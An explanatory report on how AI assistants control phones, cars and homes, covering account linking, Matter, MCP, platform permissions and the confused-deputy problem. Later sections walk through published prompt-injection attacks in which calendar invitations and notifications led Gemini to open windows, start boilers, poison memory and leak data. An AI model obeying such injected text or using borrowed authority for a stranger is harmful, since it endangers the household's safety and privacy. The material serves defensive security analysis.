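# Scoping the authority of an AI assistant that controls a phone, a car and a home

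## How does one request reach a phone, a car and a house?

An AI assistant is a program that uses a language model to interpret requests in ordinary speech or writing, then operates other software to carry them out. For years, voice assistants on phones and speakers could handle only a narrower range of requests, because they matched sentences against a fixed list of commands. In June 2024 Home Assistant, an open-source home platform (software that connects devices from several makers and passes commands to them), began to let models from Google and OpenAI control household devices, according to its *AI agents for the smart home*. By September 2026 outside agents such as Anthropic's Claude could operate devices on Google's own platform, though they could not unlock doors, according to *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents* (Constantin, 2026).

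The same assistant may also read its owner's messages and calendar on the phone and send commands to the car. One program then turns spoken requests into commands for many actuators, the device parts that change the physical world, such as locks, heaters, window motors and car doors. How much the program should be able to do is largely a question about computer security, and it is hard to discuss without knowing the route a command takes.

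In an example household, two adults, Nora and Paul, live with their seven-year-old daughter, and a guest is staying for the week. The assistant runs on Nora's phone and on a speaker in the kitchen. It can reach the lights, the thermostat, the oven, the garage door and the car. At half past five, Nora says into her phone at the office, "I'm leaving work, get the house ready."

### From a sentence to a motor

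The phone is the surface here, meaning the device a person uses to address the assistant. It turns Nora's speech into text and sends the text onward under her account. It also provides a first, indirect identity check. Nora signed in to the phone long ago and unlocked it a moment ago, so the assistant treats the words as hers. The kitchen speaker gives weaker evidence of who is speaking, because the guest or the child could say the same sentence to it. Once a household switches to Google's current voice assistant, everyone in the home can use it immediately, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*.

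Next, software has to work out what the user is asking for. Some platforms try fixed rules first. Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* describes a default setup in which a rule-based engine handles requests like "Turn on the kitchen light", and a language model gets only those the rules cannot parse, such as "It's dark in the kitchen, can you help?" Nora's request would go to the model because it names no device.

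The model now acts as the orchestrator, planning the task and deciding which tools or sub-agents to call. It might choose to turn on the hall lights, set the thermostat to 21 degrees and warm up the car for Nora. Whether "ready" includes a hot oven depends on what the family eats on Tuesdays. The garage door is harder to settle, because opening it now leaves the house open for the length of Nora's drive, and opening it when she arrives requires the assistant to keep tracking her phone's location. Turning one sentence into several actions is now ordinary, and Google's release notes for May 2026 list an expanded ability to do it. But this step involves most of the judgement in the chain, and Nora sees little of it.

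The model only produces text, so it cannot heat a room itself. Part of that text is a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and the values the tool needs, such as "set temperature, hallway, 21". Ordinary software sends the tool call to the home platform.

From there the command can travel through the cloud or stay in the house. Google's developer pages describe a cloud route that runs from the phone to Google's servers, then to the device maker's servers, and then to a hub in the house or the device itself. A speaker and a thermostat on the same wall may therefore communicate through two companies' data centres. According to Google's *Query and execute*, the maker's server receives either a query for the current state of certain devices or an execute command to change a device's state. Cars commonly work in a similar way, with the carmaker's server holding the owner's account and forwarding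 the command over the mobile network. On the local route, a hub or speaker in the house sends the command straight to the device.

The maker's server performs a second identity check. Each request from Google carries a token, a digital credential that lets its holder use a service without the owner's password. Before responding, the maker's software should verify the token and find the matching account, according to Google's *Identify and sync*. A valid token is evidence only that somebody linked this account to Google at some point. It can't establish whether Nora or her daughter spoke, or whether Nora wanted the oven hot or the model guessed that she did. For a few functions, the platform can add a check at the time of the request. Google's example is requiring a PIN before the front door unlocks.

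Then the thermostat switches a relay and the boiler fires, or a motor lifts the garage door.

### Account linking, Matter and MCP

The token on the cloud route comes from account linking, which uses the widespread OAuth standard. Google's *Implement an OAuth 2.0 server* describes the steps. Google opens the device maker's sign-in page in Nora's browser. She signs in there, so Google never receives her password for the maker's service, and she agrees to a statement such as "By signing in, you are authorizing Google to control your devices." The maker's server issues a code that typically expires after about ten minutes. Google exchanges the code for an access token, which usually lasts an hour, and a refresh token, which does not expire and lets Google get new access tokens. Google's request may specify a scope, the set of actions and data that the token covers, but that field is optional.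 Nora therefore agrees once, perhaps when she installs the thermostat, and the link works until somebody removes it. Paul can link his own Google account to the same thermostat account, because Google expects makers to support several household members, as its *Account Linking* notes. The maker's server then has one account for both adults.

Matter, an industry standard for controlling devices from different makers, makes the local route possible. *Peeking under the hood of your Matter smart home*, from its standards body, the Connectivity Standards Alliance, describes the parts. Devices join a "fabric", a private virtual network that runs over the Wi-Fi, Ethernet or low-power radio already in the house. A phone app or speaker acting as commissioner verifies that a new device is authentic and gives it network credentials. An administrator manages security and privileges on the fabric, and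 a controller sends the commands. One speaker often plays all of these roles. The thermostat can belong to several fabrics at once, so two rival platforms may each control it, with separate administrators. Version 1.6 of the standard also lets several controllers run a single fabric together, which opens every device on it to all of them, according to the Alliance's *Matter 1.6 Enables More Intuitive Setup, Multi-Ecosystem Experiences, and Context-Driven Control*. Local control covers only sending commands to devices, so the model that chose 21 degrees may still run in a data centre.

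The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an AI agent find and call tools offered by another system, covers an earlier stretch, between the model and the platform. The Agentic AI Foundation describes three participants. The host is the application the person talks to, the server is the system that offers the tools (here, the home platform), and the client connects the two. The client requests the server's tools and receives a list with each tool's name, description and expected inputs. The model picks a tool, the client sends the call, and the result goes back to the model. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a chapter of the specification, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them on its own. It also recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call.

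Authorization is optional in MCP, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). When a server uses it over the web, every request must carry a token, and the server must refuse tokens issued for a different server. Clients should ask for only the scopes they need. Home Assistant can act as the server. In the setup described on its *Model Context Protocol* page, Nora logs in to her home platform once from the AI application. Claude, for example, then asks before it uses a tool unless she tells it to always go ahead. If the AI application runs in the cloud, her home platform also has to be reachable from the internet, behind a login, even if only devices on her home network could reach it before.

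### Permission and authority

Nora has now granted the assistant several permissions. A permission is an action that a system directly allows a program to take. Authority is broader and covers everything the program can bring about, directly or through other programs, devices and people. The two words mean nearly the same thing in everyday English, which is why they came up in a mailing list exchange between Nicol, Karp and Miller (2026). Karp gave the example of someone who has permission to invoke a service, which then updates a database. That person has the authority to update the database, even though they only have permission to invoke the service.

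The same thing can happen in a home. Suppose Nora gives the assistant no access to the garage door. In the home platform, it may only mark her as "home" or "away", so that the lights behave sensibly. But Paul has set up a routine that opens the garage door whenever his or Nora's status changes to "home". The assistant can therefore open the door by marking Nora as home, even though the door would not appear on a list of its permissions. It can also text Paul that the plumber is outside and needs letting in, and Paul may well do it.

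*Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposes definitions of permission and authority for a small programming language and examines several bounds on them, including current and eventual ones. Time matters in a house because Paul can write another routine next month, and the assistant's authority will grow without anyone changing its permissions. Anyone who reviews only the permissions will underestimate what the assistant can do, and the gap tends to widen as the household automates more.

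### How it goes wrong

The assistant can err, an outsider can manipulate it, or a thief can get hold of a credential.

An assistant can make mistakes even when nobody is attacking it. When Home Assistant first let models control devices, it warned that a language model predicts the next word and will present a wrong prediction as true. Its example application was a good choice because a mistake would do little harm. A model checks each song that comes on and skips it if the band plays country music, so an error might mean that somebody hears a country song. Home Assistant also limited models to controlling and querying the devices that the user had exposed to them, and did not let them perform administrative tasks. Models have improved a lot since 2024, but a better model does not remove the ambiguity in Nora's sentence. Even a conscientious human housekeeper could preheat the oven on an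 evening when someone had left a plastic tray in it. Constantin reports that Google's setup guide for outside agents warns of "unexpected or even undesired behaviour".

Manipulation starts with something the assistant reads. Nora's assistant may check her calendar to decide what to do with the oven, and other people can add entries to it. If the assistant mistakes text in those entries for instructions, which is known as prompt injection, it may use Nora's permissions for a stranger who has none.

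A thief with a valid access token can bypass the model and send commands directly to the thermostat maker's server until the token expires, usually after an hour. The refresh token lasts indefinitely, but it is harder to use because, under Google's instructions, the maker's server also checks a secret it shares with Google. A thief who has Nora's unlocked phone can send commands without the refresh token or the secret.

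The identity checks along the route are a poor defence against these problems. When the assistant makes a mistake or follows instructions in a stranger's text, it still sends the command under Nora's account with a valid token. A stolen token is also valid until it expires or someone revokes it. In all of these cases, the maker's server may be unable to distinguish a command to open the garage door from one Nora intended.

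### What is different about physical actions

Many mistakes on a computer can be undone, partly because software designers have had decades to add undo buttons and backups. The owner can restore a deleted file or move a meeting back, though nobody can unsend a message that the recipient has read. In a house, undoing the action often restores only the device. If the assistant opens the garage door at half past five and Nora arrives at a quarter past six, she can close it with one tap, but the bicycles may already have been stolen. An oven that ran for an hour with a tray inside cools down by itself, but the kitchen may be damaged. Heating an empty house to 21 degrees only wastes some gas until somebody turns the heating down. Reversibility varies between devices, and even between two actions of the same device.

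The harm also depends on who is there. Closing the garage door is a precaution when the drive is empty, but it is dangerous when the daughter is crouching under the door to fetch a ball. Starting a petrol car's engine warms the seats in the open car park at Nora's office, but the same command fills a closed garage under the guest's bedroom with carbon monoxide. An execute command identifies a device and an action but has no field for who is nearby.

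Devices at the end of the route do little to make up for this. The Connectivity Standards Alliance acknowledges that platforms today send commands directly to thermostats, which may carry them out regardless of what the user prefers or has recently set. Matter 1.6 lets a controller instead send a thermostat a time-limited suggestion, which the thermostat's software checks against the user's preferences and current conditions before acting on it. If Paul has just turned the heating down by hand, the thermostat can reject a suggestion that arrives moments later from Nora's assistant and return a standard explanation. Makers will adopt this feature at their own pace. It is also limited to thermostats, where a wrong command usually means a cold evening or a higher bill, and the release describes nothing similar for ovens or garage doors.

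## What do home platforms let an AI agent do today?

Thermostats and ovens mostly carry out any command they receive, so limits on an AI agent have to be applied before its commands reach the device. The home platform sets many of these limits. Google and Home Assistant take nearly opposite approaches. Google bars outside agents from unlocking doors in every home, but otherwise gives them access to the whole house. Home Assistant lets an administrator's agent do anything the platform can do and leaves the household to restrict it, so a lot depends on the default settings.

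### Google, from 2024 to 2026

Google started cautiously in November 2024, when it was adding control of household devices to its Gemini chatbot on Android phones only. The software developer Simon Willison (2024), in *Control your smart home devices with the Gemini mobile app on Android*, concluded that Google had considered prompt injection "at least a bit". According to the notice he quoted, Gemini could not perform some actions on security devices, such as gates, cameras, locks, doors and garage doors. It could operate lights, heating and cooling, window coverings, televisions, speakers, washers, coffee makers and vacuum cleaners. If someone asked for an action Gemini could not perform, the app linked to the ordinary Google Home app, where they could do it themselves.

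In the same notice, Google told people not to rely on Gemini where someone could get hurt if a device failed to start or stop. Blocking actions can prevent the assistant from doing too much, such as letting a stranger open the garage, but it can't help Nora if she asks for the heater to go off and it stays on.

On 16 September 2026 Google opened early access to Home MCP, which lets outside agents access its platform through the Model Context Protocol. It works with Claude, Hermes, OpenClaw, Google's own Antigravity and any other agent that can call MCP tools, according to Li (2026) in *Google Home MCP lets Antigravity, Claude, OpenClaw, & more control your smart home*. Constantin reports that a connected agent can access every device in the home, from Nest doorbells to light bulbs, and the event history.

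Much of what Google's early testers built with it involves reading data from the home. One agent summarizes footage from several cameras. Another answers parents' questions about what their children did after coming home and supplies the video. Agents can also count a week's laundry loads or add up the hours the lights were on. They can play a spoken message through a home speaker when they finish a long task, and build a dashboard to replace the Google Home app's own screens. With Google's own Gemini for Home, paying subscribers can search camera history and create automations by voice without an outside agent, according to Neowin's *Google opens up Gemini for Home voice assistant for early access*.

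Cameras have changed the most since 2024. In that year, Google listed them among the devices on which Gemini could not do certain things, and now another company's agent can go through the footage. The comparison is somewhat inexact, because the 2024 limits applied to a different product and covered only some actions, which may never have included viewing. Still, the 2024 notice named five kinds of device, while the limit that Constantin reports for Home MCP applies only to door locks. The extent of that limit is slightly unclear, because the article describes unlocking as blocked, while its summary line puts door locks off limits altogether. An agent that could lock the front door but not unlock it couldn't let a burglar in, but it could still lock the guest out.

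For now, few households will connect an agent by accident. Early access is limited to US subscribers to the $20-a-month tier of Google Home Premium, and is available only in English. The owner has to create a project in Google Cloud, enable the Home interface, configure a consent screen, obtain a client ID and secret, enter the agent's correct return address and publish the result. Google suggests asking the agent to do the configuration, which is convenient but slightly odd for security, because the program that will receive access also prepares the screen on which the owner grants it.

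Google has finer permissions for ordinary phone apps. Under Google's *Permissions API*, an app that has passed Google's checks can request only the device types Google approved for it, and Nora chooses which of those to grant. For sensitive types, she can choose individual devices, such as sharing the garden shed lock but not her other two locks. She can change these choices later in the Google Home app, or revoke the app's token from her Google Account, which ends the app's access on every phone where she used it.

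While a developer is still testing an app, Google calls it unverified and lets it access every device in the home of a supported type, but limits it to 100 registered test users. An agent connected through Home MCP seems closer to an unverified app than to an approved one in which devices it can reach.

Google also tells developers not to request data that their app's main features don't need. This rule makes sense for a company that offers an app to strangers. It has less effect under Home MCP, because Nora creates the project and both requests and grants access to her own house.

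### Home Assistant's tool sets and addresses

Home Assistant divides a house into entities. An entity is one sensor, actuator or function, usually part of a device. Home Assistant's own voice assistant, Assist, can use an entity only after somebody exposes it by selecting it on a settings page. Home Assistant's *Exposing entities to Assist* explains that this is meant to keep people from inadvertently operating sensitive devices, such as locks and garage doors, by voice. The settings page has separate choices for Assist, Google Assistant and Alexa, so a user can let one of them run the oven but not the others.

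According to Home Assistant's *Best practices with Assist*, nothing is exposed to Assist until the owner chooses it. But in *YAML configuration for exposed entities to local voice assistant*, a thread on the platform's community forum, a user named Linwood reported that Assist had picked up one door lock by default but not another, when Linwood expected neither. A single report is weak evidence of a general fault, and the software may have changed since, but it is a good reason to check the list of exposed entities before connecting anything to it. Home Assistant also advises exposing as few entities as possible. The reasons it gives are that a long list slows Assist down and makes each request to a language model more expensive, but the advice is just as good for security.

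In 2024 the exposure list also limited what language models could access, but it no longer limits every connection. As of November 2026, Home Assistant's MCP server offers two built-in sets of tools. One, called "Device control", reads and operates exposed entities. The other, officially named "Home Assistant" but called the management set here, manages the platform itself. The management set can read logs, history and every entity, exposed or not. It can also list and reload integrations, which are the software that connects particular products to the platform, and perform any action.

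"Any action" can mean anything from turning on a light to restarting the system, according to Home Assistant's *List of available actions*. For Abode, a brand of home alarm, the actions include capturing a camera image, changing a setting on the alarm system and triggering one of its automations. Even if Nora has kept the garage door off the exposure list, an agent with the management set can open it.

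Only administrators can use the management set. If Paul has an ordinary account, an AI application that logs in as Paul can't use it. But Nora installed the system and is an administrator, so an application that logs in as her can use it.

The default settings make this the normal case. On a new installation, the MCP server's main address offers every set of tools, including sets that integrations add later. KNX, a system for building controls, already adds one. The main address also requires an administrator account. That keeps out Paul, and the guest if Nora has given the guest an ordinary account, but it also means that anyone who follows the standard instructions connects Claude or ChatGPT with the most powerful kind of login in the house. Home Assistant kept the selected sets for people who had already set up the server, so the new default did not widen access that somebody had already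 narrowed.

Nora can narrow hers too. If she removes the management set and leaves only Device control, she can also drop the administrator requirement and log Claude in with an ordinary account. She can also turn on a read-only option, which is off by default. The main address then offers only tools that change nothing, so Claude can report that the oven is on but can't turn it off.

The read-only option relies on marks that each tool's author supplies. An author can declare whether a tool only reads, whether it can alter or remove something that already exists, whether calling it twice makes a difference, and whether it reaches outside the platform. Home Assistant assumes that a tool with no marks writes, makes destructive changes and reaches outside, according to its developer documentation. So if an author forgets the marks, a read-only agent can't use the tool, even if it is harmless.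 A wrong mark is more serious because the filter relies on the marks alone. If an author marks a tool as read-only when it actually opens a valve, a read-only agent can still use it. Home Assistant passes the same marks on to AI applications, but there they only help the model decide when to call a tool.

Home Assistant applies all of these options only at the main address. Each set of tools also has its own address, which is never read-only. These individual addresses all require an administrator account, except the one for Device control.

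Suppose Nora reads about prompt injection and sets the main address to read-only, thinking that AI applications can no longer control anything in the house. Paul then uses his ordinary account to connect his own application to the Device control address, and it can operate every entity on the exposure list. Both of them followed the instructions, but Nora's setting applies only to the main address. Home Assistant can also add addresses without anyone deciding to create them. When an integration registers a complete interface for language models, Home Assistant automatically serves it over MCP, although using it requires an administrator's token.

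Even so, the Device control address is the simplest way to limit an agent's access. It is restricted to the exposure list and works with an ordinary account. No address is read-only by default, so anyone who wants an agent to view the home without controlling it has to use the main address, select only Device control and turn on read-only. Wherever Device control is available, Nora can also retrieve a plain-text snapshot of the exposed entities and their current state to check what the application can access.

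The table compares the Google and Home Assistant designs. Amazon's Alexa+, Apple's Siri and Samsung's SmartThings have their own rules, which may be stricter or looser.

| Design | What it can read | What it can change | What the platform refuses | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent on Google Home MCP | Every device, event history, camera footage | Devices; it can also speak through speakers | Unlocking doors | No access until the owner sets it up, then every device |
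| Approved phone app on Google Home | Devices of the types the user granted | The same devices, directly or by automation | Types that Google did not approve or the user did not grant; sensitive devices the user held back | No access until the user grants it |
| Agent on Home Assistant's main address | All entities, logs and history | Anything the platform can do | Logins without administrator rights | All tool sets on, read-only off |
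| Agent on the main address with read-only on | All entities, logs and history, unless the owner removes the management set | Nothing, if the tools' marks are correct | Tools without a read-only mark | The owner has to turn this on |
| Agent on the Device control address | Exposed entities | Exposed entities | Entities off the exposure list; management tools | Ordinary accounts can log in; read-only has no effect |

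### What a blocklist stops, and what it leaves open

Google's block on unlocking doors is a very short blocklist. It has an advantage over asking a model to be careful because nobody has to predict how the model will behave. If the platform blocks every agent from unlocking doors, the door stays locked even when the model mishears Nora, misinterprets her request, or treats a line in somebody's calendar entry as an order. The rule is also easy to explain to a guest.

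This restriction also blocks Nora's own requests. If she is standing on the step with her arms full of shopping, her outside agent can't let her in, however strong the evidence that she is the one asking. Google's 2024 solution, a link to the ordinary app, was a sensible compromise. It took a few seconds, but a person pressed the button, so no model could misread the request. Some platforms instead allow such an action after the user enters a PIN or responds to an approval prompt.

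Heating is the most obvious omission. Gemini could operate climate control in 2024, and Home MCP now gives agents access to thermostats. Although few people would think of a thermostat as a security device, if an agent turns the heating off in January while the family is away for a week, the pipes may freeze and burst, which could easily cost more than a burglary. In May the same command saves money. Banning it outright would be absurd, but a list of forbidden actions can't account for the weather or whether anyone is at home.

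A ban on unlocking doors also doesn't stop an agent from reading household data. Laundry counts and lighting hours are harmless for most purposes, but combined with the cameras they show when the family gets up, when the daughter comes home from school and which evenings the house is empty. Google says that people with administrator access to a home can check camera video and home-wide presence history. An agent that can read even part of this, and can also send messages from Nora's phone, could pass it to an outsider by mistake or because somebody misled it. A burglar could use that information to break in while the family is out, even if the assistant can't unlock the door.

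An agent that can play messages on the home's speakers might get a door opened without controlling the lock. If the seven-year-old is in the kitchen, a calm voice from the family's own speaker could ask her to let the plumber in. A platform would have little reason to forbid the message, because playing it doesn't operate any lock.

A blocklist checks the command an agent sends, but a routine can turn a permitted command into a different action, as Paul's garage-door routine does when Nora's status changes. In Home Assistant, a household can expose a script, which is a saved series of actions, as a tool that a language model can call directly. Home Assistant describes this as more powerful than exposing an entity. Homey, another home platform, has an MCP server that gives ChatGPT and Claude access to its routines, which it calls Flows.

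Google has dealt with part of this problem for phone apps. An automation created by an app can contain a general command, such as "play some music" at ten in the evening, which could in principle act on any device in the home. To create an automation with such a command, the app and its user must have access to all of the user's devices except cameras. When the automation runs, both must have access to every device it acts on. An app without access to the locks therefore can't unlock a door by putting the command into a bedtime routine. The rules for triggers are looser. If a spoken phrase starts the automation, the app needs no permission for the device that hears it. All these rules apply to apps that create automations. Paul wrote his routine himself, so they would not change what it does.

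A blocklist also has to recognise whatever it forbids. Home Assistant's documentation gives the example of a main water valve set up as a plain switch. Assist can't follow a request to open the valve, because it handles switches as things to turn on and off. The documentation describes this as a wording problem for voice users. A rule against opening valves would also miss this valve, for the same reason.

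New kinds of device make this harder. In May 2026, Home Assistant's *2026.5* (2026) added support for radio-controlled equipment, such as motorised blinds, garage door openers, ceiling fans and wireless wall switches. The previous release added support for infrared remotes, which many televisions and air conditioners use. Some of this equipment has been in people's garages for years without a connection to any assistant. A portable heater plugged into a radio-controlled outlet may show up on the platform only as an outlet, which hardly anyone would list as a dangerous device.

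The exposure list avoids this problem because it includes only what an agent may use. If the opt-in default works as Home Assistant describes it, the heater's outlet stays unavailable until somebody selects it. But an agent with the management set could still switch it on.

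## How can a stranger's message operate someone's home?

An agent that can switch on a heater is a problem for Nora mainly when someone else can decide when it does. A calendar invitation may be enough to give a stranger that control, even without an account in her house or a stolen token, because the assistant both reads her calendar and controls her home. Programmers ran into this kind of failure decades before language models existed, and in the classic example a billing file was lost.

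### The compiler and the billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also recorded statistics, in a file of its own, on which features of the programming language people used. To let it write those statistics, Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write to any file in its home directory, which also contained the billing records.

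Then a customer who had learned the name of the billing file gave it as the destination for the debugging notes. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the compiler wrote over the billing records.

Hardy points out that the debugging code was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission, although nobody had changed that code.

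Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a program led into using its authority for someone who lacks it. The compiler worked for both the customer and Tymshare and held authority from each. Its request to the operating system named a file but didn't show which authority it relied on. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this ambient authority, which a program uses without selecting it. They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where each door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. A thief in that world could just send the cleaner, because the doors open for the cleaner no matter who the errand is for.

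A stricter identity check would not have saved the billing records, because the operating system had already correctly identified the program making the request. As Miller and colleagues explain, the compiler had only the access it should have had, but used it for the wrong purpose. Checking the customer's permissions instead would have let customers tamper with the compiler's statistics file. The compiler had to record statistics whenever customers ran it, so every customer would have needed permission to write to that file.

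Checking file names doesn't work well either. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in its own directory, but somebody with legitimate access to that directory might want output there. It could refuse only the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files, so a programmer would have to keep a list and update it whenever a new one appeared. A home platform that forbids agents to unlock doors has a similar problem, because it also needs rules for windows and valves.

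Tymshare eventually fixed this by adding a command that let a program state which of its two authorities it was using. This solved the billing file problem, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. The last time Hardy wrote down the rule for when a program may open a file, it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". He came to prefer capabilities, which combine the name of a resource with the right to use it.

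### The same failure in a house

In Nora's house, the assistant corresponds to the compiler and the home platform to the operating system. Nora linked her accounts so that the assistant could warm the hall before she gets home, much as Tymshare gave the compiler permission so that it could collect statistics. Both permissions allow far more than their purpose requires. The window motor corresponds to the billing file, and the text that a stranger puts in a calendar invitation corresponds to the file name.

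Like the compiler's request, the assistant's command to open the window comes with valid credentials but doesn't show whether Nora asked for it or the invitation prompted it, so the platform carries it out.

The stranger is entitled to even less than the Tymshare customer, who was allowed to run the compiler and name a file. Sending Nora an invitation doesn't entitle anyone to direct her assistant. Nora starts the assistant herself by asking what she has on tomorrow. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) calls this an "authority mismatch", in which outside content influences what an agent does although its source has no legitimate authority to direct the agent.

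### Fourteen attack scenarios against Gemini

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested such attacks on Google's Gemini web and mobile applications and the Gemini-powered version of Google Assistant, using only their own accounts and surroundings. The attacker sends the victim an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document, and the attack begins when the victim asks the assistant about emails, events or files. The attacker needs the victim's email address, but doesn't need access to the model's inner workings, special hardware or expertise in machine learning.

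Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the recipient responds. The stricter settings help against strangers but do much less against a boss, a former friend or a spouse, who may have more reason than a stranger to want to know where someone is. Nassi and colleagues also expect most people to keep the default setting, which seems right.

Their 14 scenarios fall into five classes:

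- Short-term context poisoning changes what the assistant tells the user in the current conversation. It might read out abuse or recommend a link.
- Long-term memory poisoning adds something to the assistant's saved information, where it can affect later conversations.
- Tool misuse means that the sub-agent that fetched the text also does the damage, as when the calendar sub-agent deletes an appointment.
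- Automatic agent invocation means that the text arrives through one sub-agent and the assistant acts through another.
- Automatic app invocation opens other apps on an Android phone, such as the browser or Zoom, and makes use of whatever permissions those apps have.

The evidence varies by scenario. For disinformation, Nassi and colleagues rely on another researcher's earlier demonstration, and they describe a self-spreading version of the email theft as something an attacker could build. They did carry out the physical attacks, which are examples of automatic agent invocation. In these attacks, a calendar invitation caused the assistant to open the windows, turn on the boiler or switch on the lights in an apartment.

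Windows were not among the security devices that Google's notice of November 2024 had named, although a burglar can climb through one.

### Why isolating the sub-agents failed

Gemini's orchestrator assigns tasks to sub-agents for the calendar, email, the home and other services. Google had anticipated part of the problem and set two rules meant to stop trouble in one sub-agent from reaching another. Each sub-agent kept its working context private and returned only its output to the orchestrator. Only the orchestrator could start a sub-agent, so the calendar sub-agent could not call the home sub-agent directly.

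The windows opened even though both rules held. A calendar sub-agent returns a list of events, including text that other people wrote, and the orchestrator needs that text to answer the user's question. The orchestrator treated part of the text as an instruction and started the home sub-agent, which it was allowed to do. The home sub-agent then received an ordinary order from the orchestrator, the only program that could give it one.

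In this attack, the calendar sub-agent only had to report the calendar accurately, so there was no fault inside it for isolation to contain. It had no permission to operate the windows, but anyone who could write to the calendar had some authority over them. Splitting an assistant into many sub-agents gives little protection if one model reads all their output and can call any of them.

### How serious were the attacks?

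Nassi and colleagues rated the scenarios using a method adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. The method combines impact with likelihood. For impact, they graded the harm to the user's safety, privacy, money and daily operations, each from negligible to critical, and used the highest of the four grades.

Each attack's likelihood score was the average of six factors, each rated from zero to three, with more points for an easier attack. Nearly all the attacks got the same ratings. They required an ordinary laptop or phone (3), the computer skills of a graduate (2), no particular timing (3), the victim's email address (2), less than a day of preparation (3) and a routine request from the user (2). These add up to 15 points, an average of 2.5, and any average of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely". Phishing scored lower because the victim also has to type in personal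 details.

A grid then combines the two grades into a risk rating. The table's last column gives the ratings that Nassi and colleagues expect after a developer adds a set of mitigations.

| Rating as tested | Scenarios | Estimated rating with mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Opening the windows; streaming video of the user; stealing emails; a self-spreading attack | Medium |
| Very high | Stealing meeting details; phishing | Medium |
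| High | Turning on the boiler; switching the lights; locating the user; abusive content | Low |
| Medium | Spam; deleting or adding calendar events; downloading a file | Very low |
| Low | Disinformation | Very low |

Nassi and colleagues rated opening the windows as critical, their top grade, because somebody could photograph a person at home through an open window. They rated the risk of a break-in as severe, one step lower. The boiler rates lower than the windows because their scale treats switching one on as having a negligible effect on the physical surroundings. That is fair for most boilers, but it would not be fair for Nora's oven with a plastic tray inside.

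According to the study, 73% of the threats rate as high to critical, but its list shows ten out of 14, or 71%. Nassi and colleagues demonstrated the video streaming through both a calendar invitation and an email, so they may have counted it twice, which would give 11 out of 15. The difference is too small to matter. Lowering the likelihood scores by one point would still leave all ten scenarios at high or above, so the high ratings are fairly robust.

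The estimate with mitigations is much less robust. It assumes that a developer combines five of them:

- The assistant keeps the contexts of its sub-agents apart.
- It limits how many tools or sub-agents a single step can set off without the user's approval.
- Simple rules look for suspicious input and output.
- After reading outside material, the assistant can't start another sub-agent, or has to ask first.
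- The assistant works out the request both with and without the outside material, and asks the user if the results differ.

The comparison in the last item would detect a window that opens only because of an invitation. It would also interrupt Nora whenever her calendar legitimately changed the plan, such as by keeping the oven off when the family is eating out.

The lower ratings are Nassi and colleagues' own assessment; they did not measure how often attacks succeed against an assistant with these mitigations. They reasoned that an attacker would now need doctoral-level skills in AI, a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and several months of preparation, and scored the six factors again. The new total is seven points, an average of about 1.17, just inside the "unlikely" band, which ends at 1.2. One more point would move the rating for the windows from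 medium back up to high. The score might rise by that point if a lucky guess could replace detailed knowledge of the defences. Gemini also already had the first mitigation on the list when the windows opened.

### Google's reply and a second attack

Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop mitigations. In a reply included in the study, Google thanks the researchers for helping it "spot and shut down a novel prompt injection attack" but calls the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks.

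Google said it now required the user's explicit approval for potentially risky operations, including those that control devices or move from one app to another. It said it had also improved its detection of unsafe links and deployed a classifier, a model that filters malicious instructions out of incoming content. Google reran the original attacks with many variations and concluded that the defences were robust, but gave no success rates in its reply.

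Another attack soon got past them. SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, told Google in August 2025 that ordinary messages arriving on a phone could make Gemini control home devices, according to SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications*. The messages could also start a Zoom video call or poison the assistant's long-term memory. The flaw was especially worrying for drivers, who depend on voice and can't easily look at the screen. Google patched it in mid-November 2025 by improving its classifiers, and SafeBreach published the details in June 2026.

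SafeBreach reported this attack only about two months after Google had described its new defences, which fits badly with the estimate that a new attack would take a great deal of preparation. The comparison is a little unfair, because Google's defences were not the same five mitigations and SafeBreach's researchers already knew the product well, but it is the closest thing to a test of the estimate.

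The OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerability Exploited via Malicious Notifications on Android* (2026) classifies the flaw as an AI incident because researchers exploited it in demonstrations, and it mentions no victims. A University of Hong Kong security alert, *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites*, describes another Gemini flaw, also exploited through a calendar invitation, that let attackers access private meeting data and create deceptive events. The alert doesn't mention home devices.

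These attacks have also come to involve more stages. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) divides known incidents into stages such as getting in, persisting and spreading to other systems. The earliest attacks, in 2023, had two or three stages. Of twelve incidents in 2024, five showed persistence and two reached five stages. For a household, persistence may be the most troublesome stage, because deleting the invitation would not remove what the assistant had already saved.

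Google no longer describes indirect prompt injection as a problem that a patch could fix. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026), who works on Google's AI security team, says it is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on". Gavish describes a policy engine, which is ordinary software outside the model, that applies fixed rules to confirmations and chains of tool calls. Engineers can change these rules faster than they can retrain a model. Google also uses classifiers to look for attacks, and trains Gemini further to ignore instructions it finds in data. It simulates attacks with and without each defence to measure the defence's effect.

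Gavish reports that the training has reduced the success rate of attacks, but gives no figures. The simulations cover applications such as Gmail and Docs rather than ovens and windows. Google has closed the routes that SafeBreach reported, and its models have probably become harder to fool, but outsiders can't easily judge how many other routes remain.

A more suspicious model may also be less useful. *PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 17 recorded household scenes. The models seldom acted on overheard speech or on-screen text, but none of the single-model set-ups carried out any of the three actions that the scenes called for, including an alert after a real fall. With so few scenes, this is only weak evidence of a trade-off.

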